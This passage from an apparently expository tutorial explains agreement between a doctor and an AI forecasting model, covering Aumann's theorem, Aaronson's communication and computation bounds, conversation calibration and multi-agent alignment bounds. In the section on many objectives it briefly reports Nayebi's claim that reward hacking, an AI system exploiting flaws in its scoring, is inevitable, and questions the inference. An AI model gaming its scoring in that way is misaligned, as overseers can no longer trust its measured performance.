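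Separate copies become impractical when the hospital wants to match several models at once. Ten models with 11 possible values each have about 26 billion combinations of outputs. Collina and colleagues instead add a single test for each model. If $M(x_t)$ is a model's forecast, then

$$(M(x_t)-y_t)^2-(p_t-y_t)^2=(M(x_t)-p_t)^2+2(M(x_t)-p_t)(p_t-y_t).$$

A test with weight $M(x_t)-p_t$ keeps the average of $(M(x_t)-p_t)(p_t-y_t)$ within $\varepsilon$ of zero. The new forecasts' Brier score is then lower than the model's by at least the average squared difference between their forecasts, minus $2\varepsilon$. So the new forecasts can differ much from the model's only if they are more accurate. The same holds if $M(x_t)$ is a forecast that a doctor has just announced.

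## Agreement between ideal Bayesians, and what it costs to compute

A doctor who hears the model's forecast may revise their own, and the model can then respond to the revision. Economists have studied such exchanges since the 1970s, mostly for people who reason perfectly. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that two people must give an event the same probability if three conditions hold.

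1. They have a *common prior*. They start from the same probabilities for every possible state of the world and differ only in what they have since observed.
2. Each follows Bayes' rule, so that their estimate is the prior probability of the event given everything they have observed.
3. The two estimates are *common knowledge*. Both people know both estimates, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

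The third condition requires more than each person knowing the other's estimate. Aumann shows this with four equally likely states, which can stand for four kinds of patient. Patients of kinds a and d will develop sepsis, and those of kinds b and c will not. The doctor and the model, both ideal Bayesians here, can tell only some of the kinds apart. Each has an *information partition*, which divides the kinds into cells so that kinds in the same cell look alike to that party.

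| | Cell | Estimate | Cell | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | a, b | 1/2 | c, d | 1/2 |
| Model | a, b, c | 1/3 | d | 1 |

Suppose the patient is of kind a. The doctor's estimate is 1/2 and the model's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's estimate from its own data. But the model's data don't rule out kind c. If the patient were of kind c, the doctor would think kind d possible and would not know whether the model's estimate was 1/3 or 1. So the estimates are not common knowledge, and they can differ.

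The proof starts with the true state and adds every state that shares a cell with it for either party, then every state that shares a cell with one of those, and so on until there are none left to add. The resulting set consists of whole cells of the doctor's partition, and also of whole cells of the model's. If the estimates are common knowledge, the doctor's estimate is $q_1$ in each of the doctor's cells in the set, so the probability of sepsis in the whole set is $q_1$. The same argument with the model's cells gives $q_2$, so $q_1=q_2$. In the example, the set contains all four kinds of patient, and the model's estimate is not the same for all of them, so its estimate is not common knowledge.

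### Agreement by repeated announcement

Two people can make their estimates common knowledge by talking. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) restates their 1982 theorem that, if there are finitely many states, two Bayesians with a common prior who take turns announcing their current estimates will agree after finitely many messages. For the patient of kind a, the conversation runs as follows.

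| Message | Speaker | Estimate | What the listener learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doctor | 1/2 | Nothing, since the doctor would say this about any patient |
| 2 | Model | 1/3 | The patient is not d, or the estimate would be 1 |
| 3 | Doctor | 1/2 | The patient is not c, or the estimate would now be 0 |
| 4 | Model | 1/2 | Nothing more |

The doctor says 1/2 both times, but only the second announcement changes the model's estimate, because by then the doctor has heard the model's 1/3. In general, each announcement either rules out some states or changes nothing. There are finitely many states, so the announcements eventually stop ruling any out. The estimates are then common knowledge, and Aumann's theorem applies.

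*We Can't Disagree Forever*, a forum review of the 1982 paper, contrasts this with haggling, in which one side bids 10%, the other bids 90%, and they settle in between. A Bayesian instead asks what the other person must have seen to hold their estimate. In one example, two people each see one toss of a biased coin and are 90% sure that it favours heads. When the first announces that estimate, the second moves to about 94%, because the first may have seen a different toss.

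Two ideal Bayesians can exchange estimates for a long time without appearing to move toward agreement. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis constructed examples in which the parties repeat two different numbers for any chosen number of rounds and then suddenly agree. They also proved that any finite list of alternating estimates could come from two ideal Bayesians, provided that whenever one of them says 0 or 1, the other agrees at once. So two parties who keep repeating 10% and 95% might be reasoning perfectly. A hospital can't tell from a short transcript whether the theory's assumptions hold, but it can check calibration from its records.

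### How many messages agreement takes

Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* proves that the parties need at most $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ messages to bring their estimates within $\varepsilon$ of each other, if they accept a probability $\delta$ of differing by more. For $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$, this is 1,000 messages.

Let $p^{(k)}$ be the estimate in message $k$. The next speaker knows $p^{(k)}$ and has other evidence. Averaged over all the states in which message $k$ would be $p^{(k)}$, the next estimate equals $p^{(k)}$. Aaronson illustrates how strange this is with a conversation about whether useful quantum computers will exist by 2050. Bob says 5% and Alice replies 90%. If both are Bayesians with a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. A real person in Alice's position would be pleased if Bob moved to 15%.

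Because the average change is zero whatever $p^{(k)}$ was, the cross term vanishes when we expand the square of $p^{(k+1)}=p^{(k)}+(p^{(k+1)}-p^{(k)})$:

$$\mathbb E\big[(p^{(k+1)})^2\big]=\mathbb E\big[(p^{(k)})^2\big]+\mathbb E\big[(p^{(k+1)}-p^{(k)})^2\big].$$

If successive estimates differ by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $\delta$, the last term is more than $\delta\varepsilon^2$. The mean square cannot exceed 1, so successive estimates can differ this much at most $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ times. The proof requires each estimate to be right on average given itself and the one before it, so a form of calibration can later replace Bayesian reasoning.

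The bound does not depend on how much either party knows. If each had $n$ bits of data, they would have to exchange about $n$ bits to compute a typical function of all of it to within 0.1. Agreement takes less communication because the parties can agree without finding the answer that their combined evidence would give.

The messages can also be very short. Both parties can work out the estimate of an imaginary listener who hears the conversation but has no other evidence. Each then says only whether their own estimate is well above the listener's, well below it or close to it. The number of messages is still of order $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$, although the constant in Aaronson's proof is about 3,000. For some problems, parties who announce their full estimates need almost $1/\varepsilon^2$ messages, because each announcement settles one disagreement and creates another. Aaronson gives a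 different procedure that reaches agreement on the same problems in two messages.

The failure probability $\delta$ is measured under the common prior. Both parties expect to agree, but if their shared prior is wrong, they may disagree about the patients they actually meet. Aaronson concedes that it seems difficult to prove anything in that case. The calibration algorithms in earlier sections avoid this problem because their guarantees hold for every sequence of outcomes.

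### What the calculations cost

Each message may still take a very long time to compute. If the relevant evidence fills 10,000 bits, there are $2^{10{,}000}$ possible states, and an ideal Bayesian needs a probability for each one.

For parties with limited computing power, agreement alone is too weak a goal, because they could agree immediately by ignoring their evidence and both saying 1/3. Aaronson therefore asks them to imitate ideal Bayesians so closely that a referee with unlimited computing power, who sees all the evidence and the transcript, can hardly tell the difference. The parties can evaluate the quantity in question for any given state, and they can draw random samples of either party's evidence given the other's. The doctor imitates an ideal Bayesian as follows.

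1. Before the conversation, draw $K$ samples of what the model might have observed.
2. For each of these, draw $K$ samples of what the doctor might have observed as far as the model could tell. Continue in this way, with one level of samples for each message to come.
3. During the conversation, give more weight to samples that fit the messages so far, and announce the weighted average plus a little random noise.

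The noise hides small sampling errors. Without it, a tiny error could change the message whenever the estimate was near the boundary between two messages.

For a conversation of $R$ messages, the samples number about $K^R$. $R$ can be as large as $2/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$, and $K$ must be huge because few samples will fit what the parties have said. If $\zeta$ is the largest advantage that the referee may have, the number of times each party uses the two tools is of order

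$$\exp\!\left(\frac{8\ln(550/\varepsilon)}{\delta^3\varepsilon^6}+\frac{4\ln(1/\zeta)}{\delta\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

For $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$, the first fraction is about 69 billion, and the result is roughly $10^{30{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ for a conversation of at most 2,000 messages. Even with $\varepsilon=\delta=1/2$, which lets the parties differ by 50 percentage points, and by more than that half of the time, Aaronson's figure is over $2^{36{,}864}$, a number with about 11,000 digits.

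Aaronson points out that the computation time doesn't grow with the amount of evidence, and conjectures that $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ could replace $1/(\delta^3\varepsilon^6)$ in the exponent. With every other factor set to 1, that would still give $e^{1000}$, a number with 435 digits. Parties who could directly sample evidence that fits the conversation so far would need much less time. The formula is an upper bound for one method, so it doesn't prove that every method is slow.

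Bayesian agreement is easy to compute in some special cases. *Making Consensus Tractable* (Mossel and Tamuz, 2013) studies a committee whose members vote repeatedly on whether to hire a candidate and see all the votes. Their impressions are independent given the candidate's true quality. A member can then compute each vote in time proportional to the number of members times the number of rounds so far. A doctor and a model rarely have such independent evidence. If both base their estimates on the same fever, for example, those estimates will tend to err together.

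### Why the theory does not fit a doctor and a model

The common prior is the most disputed assumption. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann saw that the theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions still disagree. He did not consider this evidence conclusive, because such people may suspect each other of systematic errors.

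Aaronson gives an argument in Harsanyi's favour. If two people have different priors, something must have caused the difference, such as a teacher or a career. Before that influence they had the same prior, and everything since counts as evidence. The chain of causes eventually goes back to their genes, and it is hard to say why anyone should trust a belief that they would not hold with different genes. This may trouble two people who disagree, but it doesn't give a doctor and a neural network a common prior, because they have no shared starting point. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, considers a common prior unlikely even between two people, and says that we cannot expect an AI system to share a prior with every person on every task.

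The theory also requires each party to know the other's information partition. The doctor would have to know which combinations of the model's thousands of inputs could have produced a forecast of 35%, and how likely each combination was. The model would need a similar account of everything the doctor might have noticed at the bedside. Aumann justifies this assumption by arguing that a full description of the world includes what each person knows. His argument makes the assumption consistent, but it doesn't give either party a practical way to get that description.

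We also have little reason to think that people update as the theory requires. Aumann cites the systematic biases that the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman documented, and reports Tversky's suggestion that people may disregard unpleasant information. Aaronson observes that people often become more confident in their existing beliefs when they argue. According to the forum review, even someone who sincerely tries to follow the procedure may get stuck because they cannot work out what a reply of 70% implies about the other person's evidence.

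### Weaker assumptions

Theorists have shown that agreement does not depend on the exact form of Aumann's conditions. One older approach replaces knowledge with belief of at least some probability $p$, and *Common $p$-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (2025) extends it beyond ordinary probabilities. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian, 2026) allows two small errors. If each party can recognise the same situation, apart from errors amounting to 1% of its probability, and the two estimates have their stated values in at least 99% of it, then the estimates differ by less than 3 percentage points. Both parties must still use the same probability distribution and condition perfectly on their evidence.

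Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, weaken the common prior instead. They require the parties' probabilities to match only given the narrowest information that both could have in the actual situation. In an example with four states, Alice initially gives all her probability to *a* and *b*, and Bob gives all his to *c* and *d*. But if they learned that the state was *a* or *b*, both would assign probability 1/2 to *a*. This is enough for them to agree when the state is *a*.

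Yang and Brandenburger still assume that each person is certain of their own beliefs and handles conditional probabilities consistently. The two estimates must also be commonly certain, which is like being common knowledge but with probability 1 in place of knowledge. A doctor and a model could fail even the weaker condition on priors, since they may give different forecasts from the same patient record. Neither 2026 paper reduces the computation needed for a Bayesian estimate.

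### Many people and many objectives

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) treats the alignment of AI systems with human values as a problem of agreement. A group of $N$ agents, some people and some AI systems, must agree on $M$ objectives, such as how helpful or how harmless a response is. For every objective, any two agents' estimates must differ by at most $\varepsilon$, with probability above $1-\delta$. The agents may start from different priors. Let $\nu$ be the distance between two agents' priors and $D$ the number of possible states for each objective.

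| Setting | Cost of agreement, up to constant factors |
|---|---|
| Any procedure | At least $MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits |
| Agents first construct a common prior, and each bit changes likelihoods only gradually | At least $MN^2\,(D\nu+\log(1/\varepsilon))$ bits |
| Nayebi's procedure, with unlimited computing power | At most $MN^2D+M^3N^7/(\varepsilon^2\delta^2)$ messages |

The lower bounds hold no matter how rational the agents are or how fast they compute. Doubling the number of objectives doubles the first bound, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable, and recommends agreeing on a short list of objectives.

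The first bound supports this conclusion only if the list of values is astronomically long. For ten agents, 1,000 objectives and $\varepsilon=0.1$, it is about 330,000 bits with the constant set to 1, which is smaller than a typical photo file. The second bound can be enormous, because 100 yes-or-no features already give $D=2^{100}$ states, but it applies only to one class of procedures. Both bounds also describe the worst case. Some objectives and priors are this demanding, but real objectives may overlap or have a structure that makes agreement much easier.

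Nayebi also extends Aaronson's imitation of ideal Bayesians to many agents with limited computing power. For two agents with a common prior, one objective and $\varepsilon=\delta=1/2$, the estimate is about $10^{10^{13.28}}$ steps. Aaronson's figure for the same tolerances has only about 11,000 digits, so most of Nayebi's comes from a looser analysis and is weak evidence of how hard agreement is. A separate lower bound shows that agents who rely on this kind of sampling can need exponentially many samples in $D$ when their priors differ only on very rare states. Sampling can therefore miss rare dangerous cases. Nayebi infers that reward hacking, in which an AI system exploits flaws in its scoring, is "globally inevitable", but the proof does not involve a system that learns to exploit such cases.

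Nayebi describes the model as a best case, since real agents may be dishonest or misunderstand each other, which would make agreement harder. Agreement also doesn't guarantee safety, because the agents could all agree on a harmful objective. For a doctor and an AI model discussing a single risk, however, the general lower bound is only of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits. This bound doesn't rule out quick agreement, provided they can reach it without simulating each other's reasoning.

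## How two calibrated forecasters reach agreement

A doctor and a model can learn from past conversations instead of simulating each other's reasoning. Suppose the model says a patient has a 10% chance of developing sepsis, and the doctor wants to answer 60%. That answer is calibrated if about 60% of patients developed sepsis in past conversations where the model said 10% and the doctor answered 60%. The doctor doesn't need to work out which inputs could have produced the model's 10%. Collina and colleagues proved that two parties who are calibrated in this way agree about as quickly as the ideal Bayesians in Aaronson's theorem.

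### The conversation protocol

Each of the $T$ rounds is now a whole conversation about one patient. The doctor and the model each have their own information about patient $t$. They proceed as follows.

1. The model announces a forecast $p_t^{(1)}$.
2. The doctor replies with $p_t^{(2)}$, the model answers with $p_t^{(3)}$, and so on in turn. Each party may use its own evidence, the conversation so far and the records of earlier patients.
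3. The conversation ends as soon as two successive forecasts differ by at most $\varepsilon$, which is *ε-agreement*. The last forecast is the agreed one.
4. Both parties learn the outcome $y_t$, and the next patient arrives.

As in ordinary sequential calibration, an adaptive adversary may choose the outcomes.

### Conversation calibration

A party satisfies *conversation calibration* if each of its forecasts is calibrated given both its own value and the other party's previous forecast. For every message $k$ in which the party speaks, and every pair of values $v'$ and $v$,

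$$\sum_{t:\,p_t^{(k-1)}=v',\;p_t^{(k)}=v}(v-y_t)=0,$$

where the sum covers only patients whose conversation reaches message $k$. If the doctor answers 60% to the model's opening 10% for fifty patients, thirty of them must develop sepsis. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) also requires the opening forecast, which has no predecessor, to be calibrated on its own.

Ordinary calibration is too weak to guarantee agreement. If 40% of all patients develop sepsis, a doctor who predicts a 40% risk for every patient is calibrated but may never agree with the model. Conversation calibration rules this out. Among the patients for whom a calibrated model predicts a 20% risk, only 20% develop sepsis, so the doctor's 40% is too high for that group.

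The condition also limits how often two parties can keep giving different forecasts. Suppose the model first gives a calibrated forecast of 10% for 1,000 patients, of whom 100 develop sepsis. If the doctor answers 95% for some of them, 95% of that group must develop sepsis, so the group can include at most 105 patients, about five of whom stay well. If the model then repeats its 10% for some of the doctor's group, 90% of those patients must stay well, so it can do this for at most five patients. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that two ideal Bayesians can repeat 10% and 95% for a long time, but this calculation shows that they can do so for only a very small share of patients.

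Calibration given the whole conversation would be a stronger condition, but Collina and colleagues reject it in their tutorial because it involves too many events. If both parties use only multiples of 10%, there are $11^2=121$ possible pairs of successive forecasts at each message, but $11^6$, or about 1.8 million, possible conversations of six messages. A hospital with 100,000 patients would average more than 800 patients per pair, while most of the possible conversations would never occur.

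### Why the parties agree

The proof follows the squared error of the latest forecasts from one message to the next. Take the $n$ patients with some previous forecast $v'$ and new forecast $v$. For each of them,

$$(v'-y_t)^2=(v'-v)^2+2(v'-v)(v-y_t)+(v-y_t)^2.$$

When we add this up over the group, the middle terms cancel, because the new forecast is calibrated on exactly these patients. The group's squared error therefore falls by $n(v'-v)^2$. Adding over all pairs of values gives

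$$\sum_t\big(p_t^{(k-1)}-y_t\big)^2-\sum_t\big(p_t^{(k)}-y_t\big)^2=\sum_t\big(p_t^{(k)}-p_t^{(k-1)}\big)^2,$$

where each sum covers the patients whose conversation reaches message $k$. The squared error falls by exactly the sum of the squared changes in the forecast. Aaronson's proof has the same identity for expected values under a common prior. Here it holds for the recorded outcomes.

Patients whose conversation has ended keep their agreed forecast, so their error stays the same. If more than $\delta T$ patients are still in disagreement after message $k$, each of their forecasts has just changed by more than $\varepsilon$. The average squared error over all $T$ patients has then fallen by more than $\varepsilon^2\delta$. It was at most 1 to begin with and cannot drop below 0, so this can happen fewer than

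$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\delta}$$

times. After about that many messages, the parties have agreed on all but a fraction $\delta$ of the patients. Since the error never rises, the agreed forecasts are on average at least as accurate as the model's opening forecasts and the doctor's first replies.

### A two-bit example

Suppose a patient's probability of sepsis is $0.2+0.4a+0.2b$, where $a$ and $b$ are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model receives only $a$, perhaps a laboratory result, and the doctor observes only $b$, perhaps the patient's reaction to touch. The table shows 400 typical patients.

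| $a$ | $b$ | Patients | Sepsis cases | Message 1 (model) | Message 2 (doctor) | Message 3 (model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 20 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 40 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 60 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 80 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The model's opening forecast averages over the two values of $b$. The doctor combines it with $b$, and the model accepts the result, so for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.1 they agree at the third message. The doctor can combine the two without knowing the formula, or even that $a$ exists, after noticing that about one in five patients with a model forecast of 30% and no reaction to touch developed sepsis.

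A calibrated forecast of $v$ has an average squared error of $v(1-v)$, so the model's opening forecasts have an error of $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$. The doctor's replies have an error of 0.16 for half of the patients and 0.24 for the other half, which averages 0.20. These replies changed every forecast by 0.1 and reduced the average error by $0.1^2 = 0.01$. If the doctor had spoken first, the opening forecasts would have been 0.4 and 0.6, with an error of 0.24. The model's reply would have changed each forecast by 0.2 and reduced the error by $0.2^2 = 0.04$.

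### Why the bound is so much larger

For $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.1$, the theorem allows up to 1/(0.0025 × 0.1) = 4,000 messages, although the example needs only three. The bound is for the worst case, in which the average error falls from 1 to 0 in the smallest possible steps of 0.00025. A step is that small only if the forecasts for a tenth of the patients move by five percentage points and the rest have already finished. In the example, every forecast moves by ten points, which removes forty times as much error. There is also little error to remove, because nobody who knows only $a$ and $b$ can expect an error below 0.20.

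The bound is four times smaller if we start counting at the second message. From then on the doctor's replies are calibrated, so their average squared error is at most 0.25, and only about 1,000 further messages can leave a tenth of the patients in disagreement. The average conversation is much shorter. Each message that leaves a patient in disagreement removes at least $\varepsilon^2=0.0025$ from that patient's share of the total squared error, so after the second message there can be at most 0.25/0.0025 = 100 such messages per patient on average. Even a hundred messages would be far too many for a doctor, but no general bound can be much lower, because ideal Bayesians need almost $1/\varepsilon^2$ messages in Aaronson's hardest examples.

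The theorem counts messages until the first agreement, and the parties might disagree again if they kept talking. Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, study parties who tell each other which action they think best, and call an agreement lasting if further messages could never change it. In some of their examples, a few well-chosen bits would be enough for a good decision, but lasting agreement takes a number of messages proportional to the number of things each party might have observed. Stopping at the first agreement saves time, but the parties may have unshared evidence that would have changed the result.

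### Turning any model into a conversation partner

A trained model usually maps a patient's data to one forecast and cannot respond to a doctor. Collina and colleagues wrap it in a small program that works as follows.

1. It announces the model's own forecast as the first message.
2. When the doctor replies, it finds which of several equal intervals contains the reply.
3. It keeps a separate calibration algorithm for each message number and each interval, and announces the forecast of the one that applies. If the doctor's first reply is 37%, for example, this might be the algorithm for "message 3, after a reply between 30% and 40%".
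4. After the outcome, it updates every algorithm that made a forecast for this patient.

The intervals are necessary because a doctor may use any number, and a separate algorithm for 37.2% would rarely receive a patient. The calibration algorithm, by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, keeps the distance to calibration below $2\sqrt n+1$ over $n$ rounds. Since nobody knows in advance how many patients each interval will receive, the program restarts an interval's algorithm with a finer grid each time its number of patients doubles. The guarantee holds for every sequence of outcomes and replies, so the model is approximately conversation calibrated whatever the doctor does.

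The theorem still holds if the forecasts have a small distance to calibration, meaning that they are close to calibrated forecasts. This is because moving a forecast by some amount changes its squared error by at most twice that amount. The resulting error per message must be smaller than $\varepsilon^2\delta$, the amount by which each message is supposed to reduce the squared error.

This determines how many patients the program needs. Treating all replies in an interval of width $g$ as equal adds an average error of order $g$. Each interval receives about $gT$ patients, so the calibration algorithms add an average error of order $1/\sqrt{gT}$. The two are equal at $g=T^{-1/3}$, where both are $T^{-1/3}$. To bring this below $\varepsilon^2\delta$, $T$ must be of order

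$$\Big(\frac1{\varepsilon^2\delta}\Big)^3=\frac1{\varepsilon^6\delta^3}.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.1$, the formula gives 64 billion patients, and the constants in the proof multiply this number by about 14,000. The guaranteed number of messages also doubles to 8,000, since calibration errors may undo half of the progress. With much looser tolerances of $\varepsilon=\delta=0.2$ and the constants set to 1, the formula gives about two million patients, or more than five years at a hospital that sees 1,000 a day. An interval algorithm with the classical $T^{2/3}$ bound on the ordinary calibration error would need even more patients, because the exponent in the formula would rise from 3 to 4.

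These numbers hold even if an adversary chooses every outcome. In a stable population, 100 patients are enough to estimate a frequency to within about five percentage points. If the 121 pairs of multiples of 10% were equally common, a hospital could therefore learn the frequencies for one message from about 12,000 patients.

Another weakness is that the program's calibration algorithms ignore the patient's data from the third message on, using only the doctor's last reply and past outcomes. Suppose the doctor in the two-bit example ignores the model and always says 40% or 60%, according to $b$. The program learns that 40% of patients develop sepsis after a reply of 40%, and soon agrees with the doctor. The average squared error then rises from the model's original 0.21 to 0.24. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the doctor isn't conversation calibrated.

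*Collaborative Prediction* (2025) gives a stronger condition that makes a party keep using its own data. Among the patients who received a given pair of successive forecasts, no rule from a chosen set may have a lower squared error than the party's forecast. If the set includes constant forecasts, the condition implies conversation calibration, because a forecast that differed from the frequency of sepsis among those patients would have a higher squared error than a constant forecast equal to that frequency.

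### Several outcomes

Suppose the parties forecast $d$ outcomes, such as ten diagnoses. Calibration given the other party's entire list of probabilities would again require exponentially many conditions. Collina and colleagues instead require calibration for each outcome separately. For example, the doctor's probability of appendicitis must be calibrated given its own value and the model's previous probability of appendicitis. The parties agree when their probabilities for each of the $d$ outcomes are within $\varepsilon$ of each other.

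The squared error of a list can be as large as $d$, so the bound becomes $d/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$, or 40,000 messages for ten diagnoses with the same tolerances as before. We can avoid the factor $d$ if each patient has exactly one correct diagnosis. If diagnosis $j$ has frequency $\bar y_j$, calibrated forecasts have an average squared error over the whole list of at most $\sum_j\bar y_j(1-\bar y_j)$, which is less than 1 because the frequencies add up to 1. So after the second message, fewer than $1/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ messages can leave the forecasters disagreeing about more than a fraction $\delta$ of patients.

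### Exchanging only recommendations

Few doctors would want to state ten probabilities in every message, so in another version each party names only the treatment that is best according to its own forecast. Each party's forecasts must satisfy decision calibration given the last message, meaning that they are unbiased within each group of patients who share the same pair of recommendations, the party's own and the other party's previous one. Three treatments give nine possible pairs, regardless of the number of diagnoses.

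Suppose the model recommends antibiotics for 100 patients and the doctor recommends surgery instead. The doctor's forecasts for these patients average 20% infection, 60% appendicitis and 20% neither. With the payoffs in the earlier table of treatments, surgery has an expected value of 0.68 per patient and antibiotics 0.32. Because the forecasts are unbiased on these patients, 20 of them actually have an infection, 60 have appendicitis and 20 have neither. Switching to surgery therefore raises the total payoff from 32 to 68.

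A party accepts the other's recommendation if, by its own forecast, that treatment is within $\varepsilon$ of the best one. Otherwise it names a treatment that it expects to be better by more than $\varepsilon$, and by the calculation above it is right on average. (The formal definition of agreement requires both parties to accept the other's recommendation, but the proof uses only the judgement of the party speaking.) While more than a fraction $\delta$ of conversations continue, each message raises the average payoff by more than $\varepsilon\delta$. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so about

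$$\frac1{\varepsilon\delta}$$

messages are enough, whatever $d$ is. For $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.1$ this is 200, compared with 4,000 for exchanging probabilities. The bound is lower because the payoff rises in proportion to the disagreement, whereas the squared error falls by its square. The two values of $\varepsilon$ measure different things, however, since one is a difference in probability and the other a difference in payoff.

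An earlier workshop paper, *Trustworthy Human-AI Interaction Through Agreement Protocols*, describes a protocol that requires even less of the doctor, who either agrees with the model's recommendation or indicates the direction in which they disagree.

### More than two parties

Several specialists can join the conversation if one party, most conveniently the model, acts as a hub. The model must be conversation calibrated with respect to each specialist separately, and each specialist only with respect to the model. Nobody has to be calibrated given everyone's forecasts at once, a requirement that would again create exponentially many conditions. The conversation ends when every specialist's forecast is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the model's, which puts any two specialists' forecasts within $\varepsilon$ of each other.

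For each patient still under discussion, at least one specialist differs from the model by more than $\varepsilon/2$. With $n$ parties, some specialist therefore differs from the model by this much on at least a fraction $1/(n-1)$ of these patients, and by the usual argument that specialist's forecasts are more accurate than the model's. The model's next forecasts are at least as accurate as that specialist's. Each party therefore gives forecasts at most on the order of $n/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ times.

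The table compares the versions at $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.1$, with constants set to 1 and logarithmic factors ignored. The numbers of patients apply when all parties use Collina and colleagues' programs.

| Version | Messages | Value | Patients | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One probability | $1/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ | 4,000 | $1/(\varepsilon^6\delta^3)$ | $6\times10^{10}$ |
| $d=10$ probabilities | $d/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ | 40,000 | $d^3/(\varepsilon^6\delta^3)$ | $6\times10^{13}$ |
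| One of $A=3$ treatments, $d=10$ diagnoses | $1/(\varepsilon\delta)$ | 200 | $d^2A^4/(\varepsilon^2\delta^2)$ | $3\times10^8$ |
| One probability, $n=5$ parties | $n/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ from each party | 20,000 | $n^6/(\varepsilon^{12}\delta^6)$ | $6\times10^{25}$ |

Exchanging recommendations needs by far the least data, but 300 million patients would still take a hospital with 1,000 a day almost 900 years.

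### Ideal Bayesians as a special case

An ideal Bayesian with a correct prior is conversation calibrated, apart from chance, whatever the other party does. The Bayesian's forecast is the probability of sepsis given the patient's data and the conversation so far. The cases in which the other party last forecast 10% and the Bayesian then forecast 60% may include many different conversations, but the probability of sepsis is 60% in each, so it is also 60% across all of them.

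Collina and colleagues make this precise with a thought experiment. Just before the Bayesian speaks, someone secretly redraws the patient's outcome using the Bayesian's current probabilities. Every record of the conversation and outcome is as likely as before, and the forecast is now the true chance of the outcome. By standard results about random variation, the frequencies over many patients then stay close to the forecasts. A Bayesian may never use the same number twice, which would make the ordinary calibration error very large. But the distance to calibration grows no faster than about $T^{3/4}$, so the average distance per patient goes to zero.

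Aaronson's theorem is about a single conversation, but Collina and colleagues recover his bound, with a constant of 3, from this theorem about a long series. If two Bayesians discuss an endless series of patients drawn independently from their common prior, each conversation has the same chance of running past a given length. If at most a fraction $\delta$ of the conversations run past it, that chance is at most $\delta$, even if the Bayesians only ever discuss one patient. Collina and colleagues also obtain new results for Bayesians, such as a limit of $3/(2\varepsilon\delta)+1$ messages when the two exchange only recommended actions. For the tolerances used above, this is 301 messages.

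### What the machine and the person must do

The hospital can build conversation calibration into the model, and nothing the doctor does can undo it. To produce a message, the model only selects the right calibration algorithm and runs a short binary search, which avoids the enormous amount of computation needed to imitate an ideal Bayesian. It also doesn't need a prior, whereas Nayebi's agents first construct a common prior if theirs differ.

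The theorem also requires the doctor to be conversation calibrated. This is much weaker than requiring rationality, because the doctor may reason in any way as long as the answers have no systematic error after any particular forecast by the model. The hospital cannot program a doctor, but it can help correct such errors. If the hospital finds from its records that only 40% of patients developed sepsis when the doctor answered 60% to the model's 10%, it can tell the doctor or correct such answers automatically.

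A doctor can even meet the condition without examining the patient, by repeating a calibrated model's first forecast. The two then agree at the second message without using any of the doctor's own evidence.

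## When the agreed forecast is also accurate

Two parties can agree without learning anything from each other. Suppose a patient develops sepsis if exactly one of two signs is present. The model has data on only the first sign, and the doctor has data on only the second. Each sign is present in half of all patients, independently of the other.

| First sign (model) | Second sign (doctor) | Patients | Sepsis cases | Model's forecast | Doctor's forecast |
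|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 100 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| No | Yes | 100 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| Yes | No | 100 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| Yes | Yes | 100 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

Half of the patients with the first sign develop sepsis, and so do half of those without it, so the model forecasts 50% for everyone. The doctor does the same. Both are conversation calibrated, and they agree at the second message with an average squared error of 0.25. Anyone who saw both signs would make no errors. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) calls this a false consensus. Talking for longer wouldn't help, even if both were ideal Bayesians, because a forecast that is always 50% carries no information about the sign behind it.

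### Three standards for an agreed forecast

At a minimum, the agreed forecast should be no worse than the forecasts the parties first announced. Conversation calibration alone guarantees this, because the average squared error never rises from one message to the next. In their tutorial, Collina and colleagues describe this as collaboration doing no harm.

But the doctor's first announcement comes after the model's and may be less accurate than the doctor's private opinion. In the earlier two-bit example, the probability of sepsis was $0.2+0.4a+0.2b$. Suppose the doctor now observes $a$ and the model observes $b$. A doctor who simply repeats the model's opening forecast is still conversation calibrated, but has an average squared error of 0.24. A forecast based on $a$ alone would have had an error of 0.21.

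A higher standard requires the agreed forecast to be as good as the best rule that either party could apply to its own evidence. The highest standard requires it to match the best rule that uses both parties' evidence. The exclusive-or example shows that parties who exchange only forecasts cannot guarantee the highest standard through care alone. The guarantee also requires an assumption about how their evidence fits together.

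### Conversation swap regret

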